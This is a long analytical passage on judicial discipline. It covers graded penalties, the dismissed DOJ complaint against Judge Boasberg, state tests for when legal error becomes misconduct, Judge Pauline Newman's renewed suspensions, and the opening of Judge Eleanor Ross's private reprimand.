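The tenth factor is whether the judge exploited the office to satisfy personal desires. Neither man enriched himself, but lawyers and staff could not walk away from Draper's sexual remarks as easily as from a stranger's.

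The factors have no fixed weights, and some can count either way. Long service, for example, may show that the misconduct was out of character or that the judge had every chance to learn the rules. Draper committed more acts of misconduct than Jones, and more kinds of them. But Jones disparaged a defendant immediately after deciding whether she would go to jail, and the court counted earlier warnings against him. The judges deciding either case could have justified a censure by emphasizing the mitigating factors. The main similarity between the cases is that neither Draper nor Jones persuaded the people who heard him that he was telling the truth.

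### Whether milder penalties make enforcement likelier

The argument for graded penalties is that a body that can only remove judges will do nothing about most misconduct, because most misconduct does not deserve removal. California's history partly supports this, since the early commission could do little about a judge who was merely rude.

But the early commission did have some power, and dozens of judges left office during its investigations. Once it had milder powers, it didn't always use them, and it went six years without a vote for public censure. A range of penalties allows proportionate discipline, but the members still have to be willing to impose it.

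Graded penalties also help because they give judges something to agree to. Former Judge Israel Claustro of Orange County accepted a public censure and a bar while his case was still in preliminary investigation, according to the Commission on Judicial Performance's *Decision and Order Imposing Public Censure and Bar Pursuant to Stipulation* (2026). Gregory Kreis, a judge in Humboldt County, agreed to the same penalty and to resign irrevocably, johnchiv reports. Draper's case, by contrast, took ten months from formal charges to decision and required a six-day hearing. Settlements save that time, but the public learns only the agreed facts and hears no witnesses.

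Hyde had been disciplined five times before his removal, and the commission considered how closely his new misconduct resembled the old. The usual objection to private sanctions is that a judge can repeat the same misconduct without anyone noticing. In Hyde's case the commission did notice, but the earlier penalties had not stopped him. In Indiana, a private caution also failed to make Judge Johanningsmeier give up his friend's speeding case.

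Outsiders cannot tell from such cases how often private discipline fails, because judges who reform after an advisory letter never appear in public decisions, while those who don't may eventually appear in a removal order. Only the commission could measure the success rate, by counting how many judges who receive a private penalty are later penalized again.

Draper's case points to a different weakness, which is delay. The commission's summary of aggravating factors lists no earlier discipline, although two senior judges had complained about him by 2023. Part of the delay may have been deliberate, since the commission often pauses an investigation while the lawsuit behind it is pending, and the appeal lasted until 2025. But the commission could have privately admonished him over the emails early on, without waiting for that lawsuit. This might have changed his behaviour, and if it had not,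 the case for removing him sooner would have been stronger.

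## Legal error and misconduct: the complaint against Judge James Boasberg

Draper and Jones lost their posts over what they said and did, and nobody had to decide whether their rulings were correct. But many people who complain about a judge are objecting to a ruling. In July 2025 the US Justice Department accused James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, of misconduct over his remarks at a private meeting and his handling of a lawsuit about deportations. Another federal judge dismissed the complaint that December, and the order is a good guide to the boundary between legal error and misconduct.

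### The federal bar on complaints about rulings

A complaint against a federal judge goes first to the chief judge of that judge's circuit, a regional division of the federal courts. Under govinfo's *Title 28*, the chief judge may dismiss a complaint that is "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling". The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Rules for Judicial-Conduct and Judicial-Disability Proceedings* (2008) go further by excluding from the definition of misconduct any allegation that merely questions whether a ruling was correct.

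The Seventh Circuit's *Memorandum and Order* is a routine example. The complainant apparently believed that moving certain lawsuits from state to federal court always violates the Constitution, and that every federal judge must know it. The judge might have been wrong to refuse to send the case back, but the remedy was an appeal.

According to the official commentary on the rules, the bar exists to protect judges' independence in making rulings, not because litigants can appeal. It therefore applies even if the complainant has no way to appeal. Geyh gave the same reason for not punishing honest mistakes. Without the bar, a government that controlled the disciplinary body could influence rulings, as Poland's did.

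The bar protects the ruling itself, but a complaint about the judge's motive can proceed, such as a claim that the judge conspired with a prosecutor or ruled against someone out of ethnic prejudice or personal dislike. Under the commentary, if a judge calls a claim "frivolous" in a written opinion, the word is relevant to the case, so a complainant needs evidence from outside the ruling to show an improper motive. A slur is different because whether the ruling is correct doesn't depend on it.

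Federal judges also have more protection than many state judges when they refuse to leave a case. The federal rules treat a failure to recuse as part of the merits, so a complainant would have to allege something more, such as special treatment for a friend, which the rules list as misconduct. New York, by contrast, censured Justice Muller for failing to recuse.

### What the Justice Department alleged

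The Judicial Conference makes policy for the federal courts. Its 27 members meet in private twice a year, with the Chief Justice presiding. Boasberg attended the meeting of 11 March 2025 as one of two representatives of the D.C. Circuit. According to the department, he told Chief Justice Roberts and about two dozen other judges that the Trump administration would "disregard rulings of federal courts" and trigger "a constitutional crisis". Courthouse News' *DOJ files misconduct complaint against chief DC Judge James Boasberg* (2025) traces the allegation to The Federalist, a right-wing outlet, which cited a memo by an unnamed member of the conference.

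Four days after the meeting, Boasberg received the lawsuit *J.G.G. v. Trump*. The government accused the detained plaintiffs of belonging to a Venezuelan gang and wanted to remove them under the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law. Boasberg issued two temporary orders that day to stop the removals, but two planes had already left during his emergency hearing. On 7 April the Supreme Court vacated his orders, ruling that the detainees should have sued in the districts where the government was holding them. On 16 April Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt for disobeying the orders while they were in force.

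The department argued that the remarks and the rulings were connected. Under a doctrine called the presumption of regularity, courts should presume that officials do their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In a passage of the complaint quoted by Balls and Strikes, a website critical of the department, the department said Boasberg had turned this presumption "on its head" by predicting disobedience. It said he had no basis for the prediction, because the administration "has always complied with all court orders". It also said he had singled out a president who was a party to dozens of pending cases.

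According to the department, he then acted on his prediction. He sometimes gave government lawyers less than 48 hours to respond and threatened senior officials with prosecution for contempt. He extended his order to a whole class of detainees before the government could file its first full brief. Nightingale, in *DOJ files complaint against deportation-blocking Judge Boasberg*, quotes the department's claim that litigants expect decisions based on facts and law, "not on preconceived notions that government officials will violate the law".

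The argument has some force, because a judge can breach the code merely by appearing biased. A litigant might reasonably worry about getting a fair hearing after learning that the judge had predicted, days before receiving the case, that it would break the law.

The complaint's weakest part was its claim that the administration had complied perfectly with court rulings. Balls and Strikes cites a Washington Post analysis which found that the administration had defied about a third of the rulings against it. The law professor Steve Vladeck also disputed the department's account of the meeting. In *170. DOJ's (Ridiculous) Misconduct Complaint Against Chief Judge Boasberg*, he argued that Boasberg was passing on his colleagues' worries, as representatives at the conference are supposed to do.

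The department asked for a special committee of judges to investigate, and for another judge to take over *J.G.G.* and the related cases during the investigation. If the committee found wilful misconduct, the department wanted a public reprimand and a referral to the Judicial Conference, which could make recommendations about impeachment.

### The transfer and the dismissal

The complaint went to Sri Srinivasan, the chief judge of the D.C. Circuit. His court was hearing appeals in the same deportation lawsuit, so its judges might have had to recuse themselves from the complaint. On 26 November he asked Roberts to move it, and on 5 December Roberts sent it to the Sixth Circuit. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, an appointee of President George W. Bush, dismissed the complaint on 19 December. The transfer dealt with the conflict over the lawsuit, but any circuit's chief judge would have had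 a connection to the Judicial Conference, because they are all members.

Sutton's order, the Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit's *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct*, addresses Boasberg's remarks and his rulings on separate grounds.

Sutton began with the missing evidence for the remarks. The department had cited a document called Attachment A but had not attached it. The D.C. Circuit pointed this out and warned that it would consider the complaint as it stood unless the department sent the document, but the department did not send it. Without it, Sutton could not tell what Boasberg had said, whether he was answering a question, or whether the concerns were his own. The department also mentioned a Fox News clip, but it only repeated the allegation.

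Sutton dismissed a similar complaint from James Fitzpatrick on the same day. In that order, also titled *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct* (2025), he noted that the anonymous source in The Federalist's article had described Boasberg as relaying "his colleagues' concerns", which contradicted the accusation based on that article.

The department confirmed in a separate lawsuit over public records that Attachment A exists. In *207. The Justice Department Beclowns Itself (Again)*, Vladeck guesses that the department withheld it either because it does not support the allegation or because the department did not want to reveal how it got the document.

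Sutton then found that the remark, even if Boasberg had made it, did not breach the rules. The conference exists partly so that judges can talk candidly about running the courts, and its usual topics include judicial independence and relations with the other branches. The possibility that officials would disobey court orders, "whether rightly feared or not", was close enough to those topics. The Chief Justice had raised similar concerns in his 2024 annual report.

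The department had also cited Canon 3(A)(6) of the federal code, which forbids public comment on the merits of a pending or impending case. Sutton answered that Boasberg had not mentioned any case, that *J.G.G.* did not yet exist, and that a confidential meeting is not public.

The complaints about the lawsuit failed instead because they concerned the merits of rulings. Sutton recognized one narrow exception. Departing from the law can be misconduct if there is clear and convincing evidence that the judge did so deliberately, out of disagreement or wilful indifference. The department had described Boasberg as "undeterred" by the Supreme Court's decision. But that decision concerned his earlier orders, and Sutton did not think it proved that Boasberg was wilfully indifferent when he later dealt with a different question. He wrote that when the government and a trial judge disagree about the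 law, "the answer is to invoke the appellate process, not the misconduct process".

He also rejected the request for a new judge. A judicial council can stop a judge who has committed misconduct from handling cases, but it cannot use the complaint process to reassign a particular case, so even a successful complaint would not have taken *J.G.G.* away from Boasberg.

The department did not seek review before the deadline. In *Judicial Misconduct Complaint Against Judge Boasberg Dismissed* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Jonathan Adler found the dismissal unsurprising "whatever one thinks of Judge Boasberg".

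Attachment A might have supplied the missing evidence, but it would not have affected the other grounds. The finding that the remark was acceptable is the easiest to confine to this case, because Sutton relied so much on the private setting. A newer complaint concerns public remarks. In September 2026 the department accused seven federal judges in Minnesota of misconduct after The New York Times published interviews about the local effects of an immigration operation. The court's chief judge, Patrick Schiltz, had spoken of the administration's "disregard for court orders".

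In the Democracy Defenders Fund's *Statement of Former Judges on the September 30, 2026 Judicial Misconduct Complaint* (2026), 174 former judges urged the Eighth Circuit to dismiss the complaint against Chief Judge Schiltz. They argued that he had declined to discuss pending cases and had described how his court was functioning, which is part of a chief judge's job. They relied on Sutton's order, but they needed a broader principle than his because Schiltz's interview with a national newspaper was not confidential.

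### When states discipline judges for legal errors

California's judicial conduct commission rebuked Judge Richard Oberholzer of Kern County in a private advisory letter for dismissing a criminal case after the prosecution said it was not ready to proceed. In *Oberholzer v. Commission on Judicial Performance* (1999), the state's leading case on legal error, the California Supreme Court held that the commission may discipline a judge for a legal error only if there is clear and convincing proof that the error involved intentional disregard of the law, disregard for fundamental rights, bias, abuse of authority, bad faith or some other motive besides doing the job faithfully. The Daily Journal's *When does legal error become a judicial ethics violation?* (2024) explains that lawyers call this standard "legal error plus".

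The court ordered the commission to withdraw the letter. The commission had also charged an appeals judge, Anthony Kline, with wilful misconduct because he declined in a dissent to apply a state supreme court precedent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Curbs Power of Judicial Watchdog*. Kline had openly disregarded binding law, so the wording of the *Oberholzer* test could arguably cover him. But his dissent did not decide the case, and he used it to explain to the higher court why he thought its precedent was wrong. A rule against intentional disregard of the law can therefore cover principled disagreement as well as defiance.

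Louisiana's supreme court took a different approach in *In re Quirk* (1997), a case about a city judge who made church attendance a condition of probation. Under its test, a legal error is misconduct if the ruling contradicted clear and settled law and the error was also egregious, part of a pattern, or made in bad faith. The first requirement protects a judge who picks the wrong side of an open question, however often. The second allows discipline for a sufficiently serious error without proof of a bad motive.

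Massachusetts gives judges more protection. By statute, its commission may not act against a judge for findings of fact or conclusions of law unless there is fraud, a corrupt motive, bad faith or a clear breach of the code. An egregious or repeated error is not a separate ground there, though it can be evidence of bad faith.

California's supreme court defined three forms of judicial bad faith in *Broadman v. Commission on Judicial Performance* (1998): acting for a corrupt purpose, knowingly exceeding the powers of the office, and exceeding them while consciously disregarding their limits. Knowing that a ruling is unpopular or likely to fail on appeal is not bad faith by itself. In *Inquiry Concerning O’Flaherty* (2004), the Commission on Judicial Performance also treated utter indifference to those limits as bad faith, so a judge cannot escape discipline by never checking what the law allows.

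An egregious error is one that no competent judge should make, particularly if it deprives someone of a basic protection such as a lawyer or a hearing. Repetition also matters, because a single mistake may come from ignorance or haste, but a judge who repeats it after being corrected can no longer claim ignorance.

The Judicial Conduct Reporter (2020) describes an Arizona eviction case that is useful for comparing the tests. The tenant, Brittany Gordon, denied breaking her lease and offered a defence at a hearing. The state's rules then required a trial, but the judge signed a judgment against her without one and added past-due rent. Arizona's commission publicly reprimanded the judge in 2015 for multiple errors. The table varies the facts and gives the likely answer under each test.

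| Why there was no trial | California | Louisiana | Massachusetts | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule was unclear and the judge misread it | No misconduct | No misconduct | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| The rule was clear and the judge carelessly ignored it once | Misconduct if it shows disregard for fundamental rights | Misconduct if egregious | Probably no misconduct | No misconduct |
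| The judge kept skipping trials after higher courts objected | Misconduct, as intentional disregard of the law | Misconduct, as a pattern | Misconduct if the repetition proves bad faith | Misconduct if the proof of wilfulness is clear and convincing |
| The landlord was the judge's friend | Misconduct | Misconduct | Misconduct | Misconduct, as special treatment for a friend |

The tests differ most on a single careless error. If the judge had jailed Gordon without a required hearing, California and Louisiana could more easily discipline the judge for even one lapse, because Gordon would have lost her liberty. The federal rule would still require evidence that the judge acted deliberately or for an improper reason, so a person wrongly jailed by a careless federal judge can seek release from a higher court but probably cannot get the judge disciplined.

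### Bias that shows only in rulings

A judge who dislikes a group of litigants can disbelieve their witnesses, refuse them extra time and deny them bail without ever voicing that dislike, giving an ordinary legal reason for each decision. A complaint that only listed those decisions would fail under the merits bar, though a judge who used a slur would face discipline. Boasberg's critics raise a version of this problem. *Boasberg's Law* (Turley, 2026) describes a "pattern of unilateral actions" in the judge's rulings.

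Sutton replied that the department could ask Boasberg to recuse himself and appeal if he refused. He also quoted the Supreme Court's view that "judicial rulings alone almost never" justify a motion claiming bias. A wrong ruling is weak evidence of bias because honest judges also make wrong rulings. The Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's orders, but four justices dissented at least in part, so other judges could hold his view of the law. The government also got its remedy in just over three weeks, without proving anything about his motives.

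Appeal works less well against the discreet judge. Higher courts usually defer to trial judges on whether a witness is believable or how quickly a case should move, so each biased decision may survive appeal. The bias might be visible only across many cases. If a court assigns cases at random, one can compare how often a judge rules against a group with how often the judge's colleagues do. The federal rules already treat delay this way. A slow decision in one case falls under the merits bar, but habitual delay in many unrelated cases can be misconduct.

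Such a comparison has to include all the judge's relevant rulings, not only those that angered a critic. Even then, a large difference is a reason to look for a cause. It doesn't prove prejudice, since the judge may hold an unusual but honest view of the law.

Recusal is also an imperfect answer to complaints about a judge's manner. In February 2025 the department complained that another Washington judge, Ana Reyes, had shown hostility and potential bias at a hearing on transgender people's military service. Srinivasan dismissed the complaint on the ground that the department should have asked her to recuse herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Complaint Against Judge in Trans Military Ban Case Tossed* (2025). Under the commentary on the federal rules, however, the bar on complaints about the merits of a ruling does not cover egregiously hostile treatment of litigants, and chief judges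 should not dismiss an otherwise valid complaint merely because an appeal seems available. Recusal would have protected the department in that case but would not have settled whether Reyes's behaviour was acceptable.

Sutton's treatment of bias is open to a similar criticism. The department offered Boasberg's remark as evidence of his motive from outside the rulings, and such evidence can take a complaint past the merits bar. Sutton nevertheless classed the remark and rulings together as merits-related. The result is easier to defend than that classification, because a prediction that officials may disobey court orders, perhaps made on behalf of colleagues, is very different from personal dislike or ethnic prejudice, and the department never produced the document that might have shown more.

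## Federal judges disciplining each other: the suspension of Judge Pauline Newman

The complaint against Boasberg never got past a chief judge. If a complaint goes further, other federal judges investigate it, decide whether there was misconduct and choose the penalty. They do this without the lawyers and members of the public who sit on state conduct commissions, and they often work with the judge they are judging. The case of Pauline Newman, a 99-year-old appeals judge, has strained this arrangement. Her colleagues stopped giving her new cases in 2023 and later suspended her for refusing medical tests.

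### From complaint to final review

Federal judges discipline one another under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The Act covers misconduct and disability, which is a mental or physical condition that leaves a judge unable to do the job. It does not apply to Supreme Court justices.

Anyone can file a complaint with the court of appeals for the judge's circuit. A chief judge who learns of a problem another way can "identify" a complaint by opening a case with a written order. The chief judge then reviews the complaint and may make a limited inquiry, but may not resolve real disputes about the facts. Most complaints end at this stage, many because they attack the merits of a ruling. The chief judge can also close a case if the accused judge has already corrected the problem.

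Otherwise the chief judge appoints a special committee, which normally consists of the chief judge and equal numbers of trial and appeals judges. It can summon witnesses and demand documents. It then reports to the circuit's judicial council and recommends what to do.

The council can dismiss the complaint or investigate further. If it acts, it can censure or reprimand the judge publicly or privately, as in the private reprimand of Judge Eleanor Ross. It can ask the judge to retire, or certify that the judge is disabled. It can also stop giving the judge new cases, but only "on a temporary basis for a time certain".

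The Act forbids councils to order the removal of a life-tenured judge, because federal judges hold office "during good Behavior" under Article III of the Constitution and the only established way to remove them is impeachment. A council that finds possible grounds for impeachment must report them to the Judicial Conference, which can refer the matter to the House.

The judge can ask the Judicial Conference's national Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability to review the council's order. In its latest decision on Newman, *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026), the committee said it looks for errors of law, clear errors of fact and abuse of discretion, and otherwise defers to the council. Review usually ends there, because section 357(c) of Title 28 makes decisions under the Act final and bars the courts from reviewing them.

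### The inquiry into Newman's fitness

In 1984, Newman joined the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals about patents, trade, veterans' benefits and money claims against the government. She has written more than 300 dissents, which earned her the nickname "Great Dissenter", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid*.

In early 2023 the court's chief judge, Kimberly Moore, suggested that Newman retire or take senior status, a form of semi-retirement with fewer cases. Newman refused both. Moore then opened a complaint against her, finding probable cause to believe that poor health had left Newman unable to do an active judge's work and that her delays were harming the court. Moore cited health problems in 2021, a fainting episode in 2022, and the concerns of other judges and staff.

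The Federal Circuit's judicial council, which consists of its active judges, stopped assigning Newman new cases in March 2023 and refused to resume that June. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Judicial Council Won’t Restore Newman to Case Assignments* (2023) reported that by then she had seven overdue opinions, all pending for more than 100 days and three for more than 200. Four were in cases without oral argument, which judges usually decide fastest.

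According to the Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025), more than a dozen employees gave sworn statements describing Newman's confusion, memory loss, anger and apparent paranoia, and her own emails showed the same. In 2023 her side dismissed the statements as "petty grievances" without disputing particular incidents. In 2025 she blamed her trouble with computers on a new login system. The council answered that the technical staff had noticed her decline long before the court introduced the system.

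Moore and two colleagues formed the special committee. They ordered Newman to see a neurologist and to take neuropsychological tests, several hours of standard exercises that measure memory and thinking. They also asked for medical records and an interview. Newman refused and instead submitted reports from two doctors she had chosen.

The special committee first investigated whether Newman was disabled. It concluded that it could not tell without the tests she had refused, and then considered whether the refusal was misconduct. On 20 September 2023, the full council unanimously decided that it was and suspended her from hearing cases for a year. According to IPWatchdog's *High Court Denies Judge Newman’s Case Against CAFC Chief Judge* (2026), the council called her doctors' reports "not remotely an adequate substitute" for the examinations it wanted.

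All of Newman's suspensions since then have been penalties for refusing to cooperate. The council has never found her disabled and has repeatedly said it is not deciding that question.

### Newman's experts and the renewed suspensions

The council renewed the suspension in September 2024. Later that month, Newman asked it to reconsider and submitted a new report from Aaron Filler, a neurosurgeon. He had interviewed her and performed a CT perfusion scan, which shows blood flow in the brain, and concluded that she was fit to work.

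The special committee hired three experts to review Filler's report, and lawyers questioned them and Newman's three experts under oath. The committee's experts testified that doctors do not normally use such scans to assess thinking and memory. Filler accepted that the scan could not rule out every form of dementia. Another of Newman's experts, Dr Rothstein, testified that he had advised her to take the tests she was refusing.

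Newman complained that the council believed experts who had never examined her over three who had. But the council's experts had little chance to examine her, because she refused every examination the special committee ordered. Rothstein's testimony also makes it hard to argue that the tests were pointless.

This evidence supports testing Newman but does not establish that she is impaired. For example, her medical records include notes of "memory impairment", and the council found only that these notes strengthened the case for tests.

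On 29 August 2025 the court's other 11 judges unanimously suspended Newman for a third year (Davis and Schliep, 2025, *Judge Newman's Suspension Extended Once Again*). Newman denied being disabled, but she had urged the council to stop demanding tests and decide the question on the evidence it had. If it had found her disabled, the council could have certified this to the President, who could have appointed an additional judge. Her lawyer, Greg Dolin, told the court that the only effect on Newman would be to make her its most junior judge instead of its most senior, Law & Crime reported.

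If Dolin was right, Newman would have faced milder consequences for being found disabled than for refusing to help investigate whether she was. The council replied that it could not declare a judge disabled merely to close the case. Most of its members would have had to sign a certificate that she was unable to do her job, and they did not think the evidence was conclusive.

### Going to court

Newman had sued Moore and the other judges in May 2023. A federal trial court dismissed the last of her claims in July 2024, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 22 August 2025.

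The case depended on the distinction between facial and as-applied constitutional challenges. A person can argue that a statute is itself unconstitutional (a facial challenge) or that officials used it unconstitutionally in a particular case, even if the statute is valid (an as-applied challenge). *DC Circ. Leaves Judge Newman's Suspension Intact* (Davis, 2025) reported that Newman's facial challenge failed because she did not show that the statute behind her suspension was unconstitutional. The D.C. Circuit held that section 357(c) prevented it from considering her as-applied claims.

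The D.C. Circuit therefore did not decide whether Newman's colleagues had treated her lawfully. Dolin stressed that the judges had followed binding precedent while acknowledging that it might be wrong (IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Kills Judge Newman’s Appeal While Hinting at Constitutional Problems* (2025)).

Pauline Newman's *Petition* (2026) asked the Supreme Court whether section 357(c) protects a council that exceeds its powers under the Act and the Constitution, and whether a court that cannot review past orders can still forbid unlawful ones in future. On 15 June 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, leaving both questions open. The president of the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented Newman, said that no Article III court would ever rule on the merits of her complaints.

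The bar on court review prevents a disciplined judge from fighting colleagues in court for years, in cases that other federal judges would still decide. But review matters more when the same body investigates and decides. State supreme courts have accepted commissions that do both largely because a court can correct any unfairness afterwards. Newman had no such court. The national committee considered her constitutional arguments, but it is an administrative body made up of judges, not a court.

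### "Temporary" and "for a time certain"

The national committee upheld the third suspension on 24 March 2026. Newman had argued that it was neither "temporary" nor "for a time certain", as the Act requires. She said temporary meant a year at most, because no council had ever suspended a judge for longer. She also argued that a council could not get around the limit by issuing a new order every year, since that would make the suspension permanent unless she complied.

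The Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability answered by citing the case of Thomas Porteous, a federal trial judge in Louisiana. The Fifth Circuit's council partly suspended him in December 2007, while the Judicial Conference considered whether to refer him for impeachment. In September 2008 the council stopped all new assignments to him for two years, and in September 2010 it extended that order.

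Porteous's case disproves Newman's claim that no council had suspended a judge for more than a year or renewed a suspension. It gives weaker support for renewing a suspension indefinitely. His council had already referred him for possible impeachment, so Congress could end the matter, which it did by removing him in December 2010. Newman's council has made no such referral, and her suspension has no similar end in sight.

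"For a time certain" is the easier part of the requirement to satisfy, and each order against Newman did so by setting a fixed end date. But a council could also satisfy it by issuing one-year orders for the rest of a judge's life. Only the word "temporary" can rule this out, and the Act does not define it.

The national committee did not give councils unlimited power to renew suspensions. It reasoned that a suspension remains temporary while there is a real prospect of resolving the case. During the second year, the special committee had considered new expert evidence that might have ended the dispute. It could have concluded, for example, that the tests were unnecessary or that it already had enough proof of disability. The national committee added that it might have viewed this renewal differently if it had already reviewed and upheld the first one. This suggests that a council with no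 new evidence would find another renewal harder to justify.

The national committee also cited a Senate report on an earlier, similar bill. The senators wanted suspension to be rare and "only as an interim sanction", and gave as examples a judge being treated for alcoholism or clearing a backlog. These examples help Newman because treatment and backlogs usually end, but they also help the council because the judge in each can return to work by dealing with the problem.

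The council relied heavily on Newman's ability to end her suspension herself. Its lawyers had told the D.C. Circuit that "the keys" to the suspension were in her pocket, and the council said the tests were noninvasive and could be completed in one day. The suspension works much like civil contempt, in which a court can jail a witness who refuses to testify and release the witness once they agree to do so.

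However, taking the tests would not necessarily return Newman to work. It would end her refusal to cooperate but leave open whether she has a disability. The council had also stopped assigning her cases before she refused anything. She would have to submit to an order she considers unlawful, and no court could rule on it first.

### Suspension or removal

Newman's larger objection was constitutional. She argued that deciding cases is the essence of a judge's office, so a judge who may decide none has in effect lost the office, which only Congress can take away. She relied on a 1985 opinion by Judge Harry Edwards of the D.C. Circuit, who warned that a suspension could become "the functional equivalent of removal".

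The national committee replied that the Constitution gives judicial power to courts, not to individual judges. Newman kept her title, salary, benefits, chambers and a law clerk, and the council let her finish the cases she already had. A removed judge would lose the office permanently. A national commission on judicial discipline had concluded in 1993 that taking cases away from a disabled judge does not amount to removal.

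Congress could not sensibly have wanted litigants to keep appearing before an incapacitated judge until it impeached the judge. A short suspension to protect litigants is easy to reconcile with life tenure. But if a judge who keeps her title and salary has not been removed, a council could stop her from hearing cases forever. The national committee avoided that conclusion by stressing that Newman's suspension was temporary, so its position that she was not removed depends on how it treats renewals of the suspension.

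Newman also argued that misconduct serious enough for a three-year suspension must be serious enough to refer for impeachment. The committee pointed out that councils had never referred a judge merely for refusing to cooperate with a disability inquiry. The referrals of the previous twenty years involved sexual misconduct, repeated abuse of a spouse, a felony conviction, and perjury and bribery. Congress had not acted on the last two referrals, and it can impeach a judge without one.

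This reply shows that a referral was not required. It also shows why a council might prefer to renew a suspension, which it can do by its own vote, since Congress may never respond to a referral.

### Colleagues as witnesses, investigators and judges

The first argument for peer discipline is that judges know one another's work. A lawyer waiting for a patent ruling can see that it is late but may not know which of the three judges is holding it up. Newman's colleagues knew which opinions she had assigned to herself and how long other judges took to write theirs. Court staff saw her every day. If federal discipline had depended on complaints from outsiders, perhaps nobody would have asked whether she was well enough to work.

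Peer discipline also keeps politicians out of the process. If the Justice Department could order judges to take cognitive tests, a government could use that power against any elderly judge who blocked its policies. The department's complaint against Boasberg went to other judges, who could dismiss it. An agency under the President's control might not have dismissed it.

Critics of self-regulation usually fear that judges will be too kind to each other. The D.C. Circuit took a more favourable view of self-regulation in a 1987 case brought by Alcee Hastings, a federal trial judge under investigation. It reasoned that judges ignore inadmissible evidence every day and are unlikely to prejudge a colleague. The risk, if any, was that "an empathetic decision-maker" would fail to protect the public.

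Discipline by peers also needs some way to compel cooperation. The Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit warned that a judge willing to wait out a first suspension could otherwise "set at nought" the system. This is a good argument for penalizing a refusal to cooperate, but another circuit's council could impose the same penalty.

The argument against peer discipline is strongest when the colleagues are also witnesses. Moore opened the case and chaired both the special committee that investigated it and the council that decided it. *Newman v. Moore Appellees Brief* (2025), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in the judges' defence, lists all her official roles. According to Newman, council members also supplied eyewitness information for Moore's first order.

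The national committee rejected this objection, citing *Withrow v. Larkin*, the 1975 decision that one agency may investigate and judge the same case. It noted that the council had only to decide whether Newman had refused to cooperate, and that no council member needed to testify about that. But it conceded that if the council had to decide whether she had a disability, the judges might have to testify about what they had seen, and combining the roles of witness, investigator and judge "could present too high a risk of an unfair tribunal".

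The two questions are connected, however, because refusing the tests was misconduct only if the special committee had good reason to order them, and part of that reason was what Newman's fellow judges had noticed. Rothstein's advice and the sworn statements from staff make the council's decision less dependent on those judges, although the staff work for the court that Moore leads.

Newman's lawyers go further and accuse her colleagues of trying to silence a frequent dissenter. Her record of dissent is weak evidence of that, because she had dissented for decades before anyone opened an inquiry. The employees' accounts and the overdue opinions are a more ordinary explanation for the suspension. But many of the judges who suspended her had joined rulings she dissented from, so even a justified decision could look like revenge.

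Personal knowledge of disputed facts would disqualify a judge from an ordinary case. The disciplinary rules are more relaxed and do not disqualify judges simply for knowing the accused as a colleague. That is sensible for a large circuit, where many of the judges work in different cities, but harder to defend for a court of twelve active judges in one building.

Transferring the case to another circuit would have kept discipline within the judiciary while removing most of these conflicts. Newman repeatedly offered to take tests from doctors chosen by another circuit. Her colleagues answered that they would reconsider a transfer after she took the tests they had ordered. One reason to refuse a transfer is that a judge should not be able to get a new tribunal by disobeying the first. But refusing the transfer gave Newman her best argument, and three years later the council still had no test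 results.

The advocacy group Fix the Court counted 28 misconduct complaints transferred to other circuits since 1980 in *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024). The report quotes a filing in which Newman claimed that the complaint against her was the first against an appeals judge to reach a committee investigation and stay in the same circuit. If she is right, the Federal Circuit departed from the usual practice in a case where its judges were potential witnesses.

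### The Eleventh Circuit takes over

Chief Justice Roberts transferred the case to the Eleventh Circuit in August 2026, but the public learned of this only on 6 October, according to *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot at proving whether or not* (Perez, 2026). The rules allow a transfer only "in exceptional circumstances" and at the request of a chief judge or a judicial council, so the request presumably came from the Federal Circuit, which had resisted a transfer for three years.

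Meanwhile, on 16 September, a Republican House member had introduced a bill to limit judicial suspensions, apparently unaware that the case had moved. Law360's *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions* reports that the sponsor saw "major flaws" in the system. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill* thought that the Act had worked well for nearly fifty years, but that Newman's case had exposed gaps the bill could address.

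A limit on renewals would protect judges against permanent suspension, but it could also let an impaired judge return by refusing tests until the suspension could no longer be renewed. Requiring a transfer whenever colleagues are likely to be witnesses would address the conflict of interest more directly, but it would not give the suspended judge access to a court.

The third suspension was due to expire on 29 August 2026, but Law360's *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* still described Newman as suspended in October. Lawyers interviewed for the article welcomed a neutral evaluation but worried about how much of it the public would see. The Eleventh Circuit's council now has the original council's powers, so it can order its own tests and decide whether Newman is disabled. In March, the national committee wrote that if there was a transfer, it expected her to keep her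 promise to undergo further medical evaluation.

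## Secrecy and publicity: the private reprimand of Judge Eleanor Ross

Newman's dispute with her colleagues has been public since 2023. The Eleventh Circuit, which now has her case, dealt much more quietly with one of its own trial judges. In February 2026 its judicial council privately reprimanded the judge for misconduct that included lying to investigators, and the findings published in May did not name her. Within a week, the press identified her as Eleanor Ross of Atlanta.

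### The complaint and the findings

The fullest official account is *In re Judicial Complaint* (2026), in which the national Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability reviewed the reprimand. The case began when a law clerk, a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, reported that Ross had repeatedly had sex with a police officer in her chambers during working hours, within earshot of staff. The clerk also reported that Ross failed to mentor her clerks or edit their work, yelled at them, and once mentioned drinking too much at an event for a district attorney.

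William Pryor, the circuit's chief judge, put the allegations to Ross on 29 September 2025. She had three weeks to answer but replied the same day, calling them "outrageous" and "baseless". She seemed to know which clerk had reported her, and she implied that the clerk was retaliating for criticism. The next day Pryor opened a complaint himself and appointed a special committee.

The special committee's lawyers interviewed six former clerks. The investigation also covered messages, security footage, visitor logs, and court records that might reveal a conflict of interest. On 10 October Ross withdrew her denials and admitted that they were false, according to a letter to Pryor from the House Judiciary Committee (2026).

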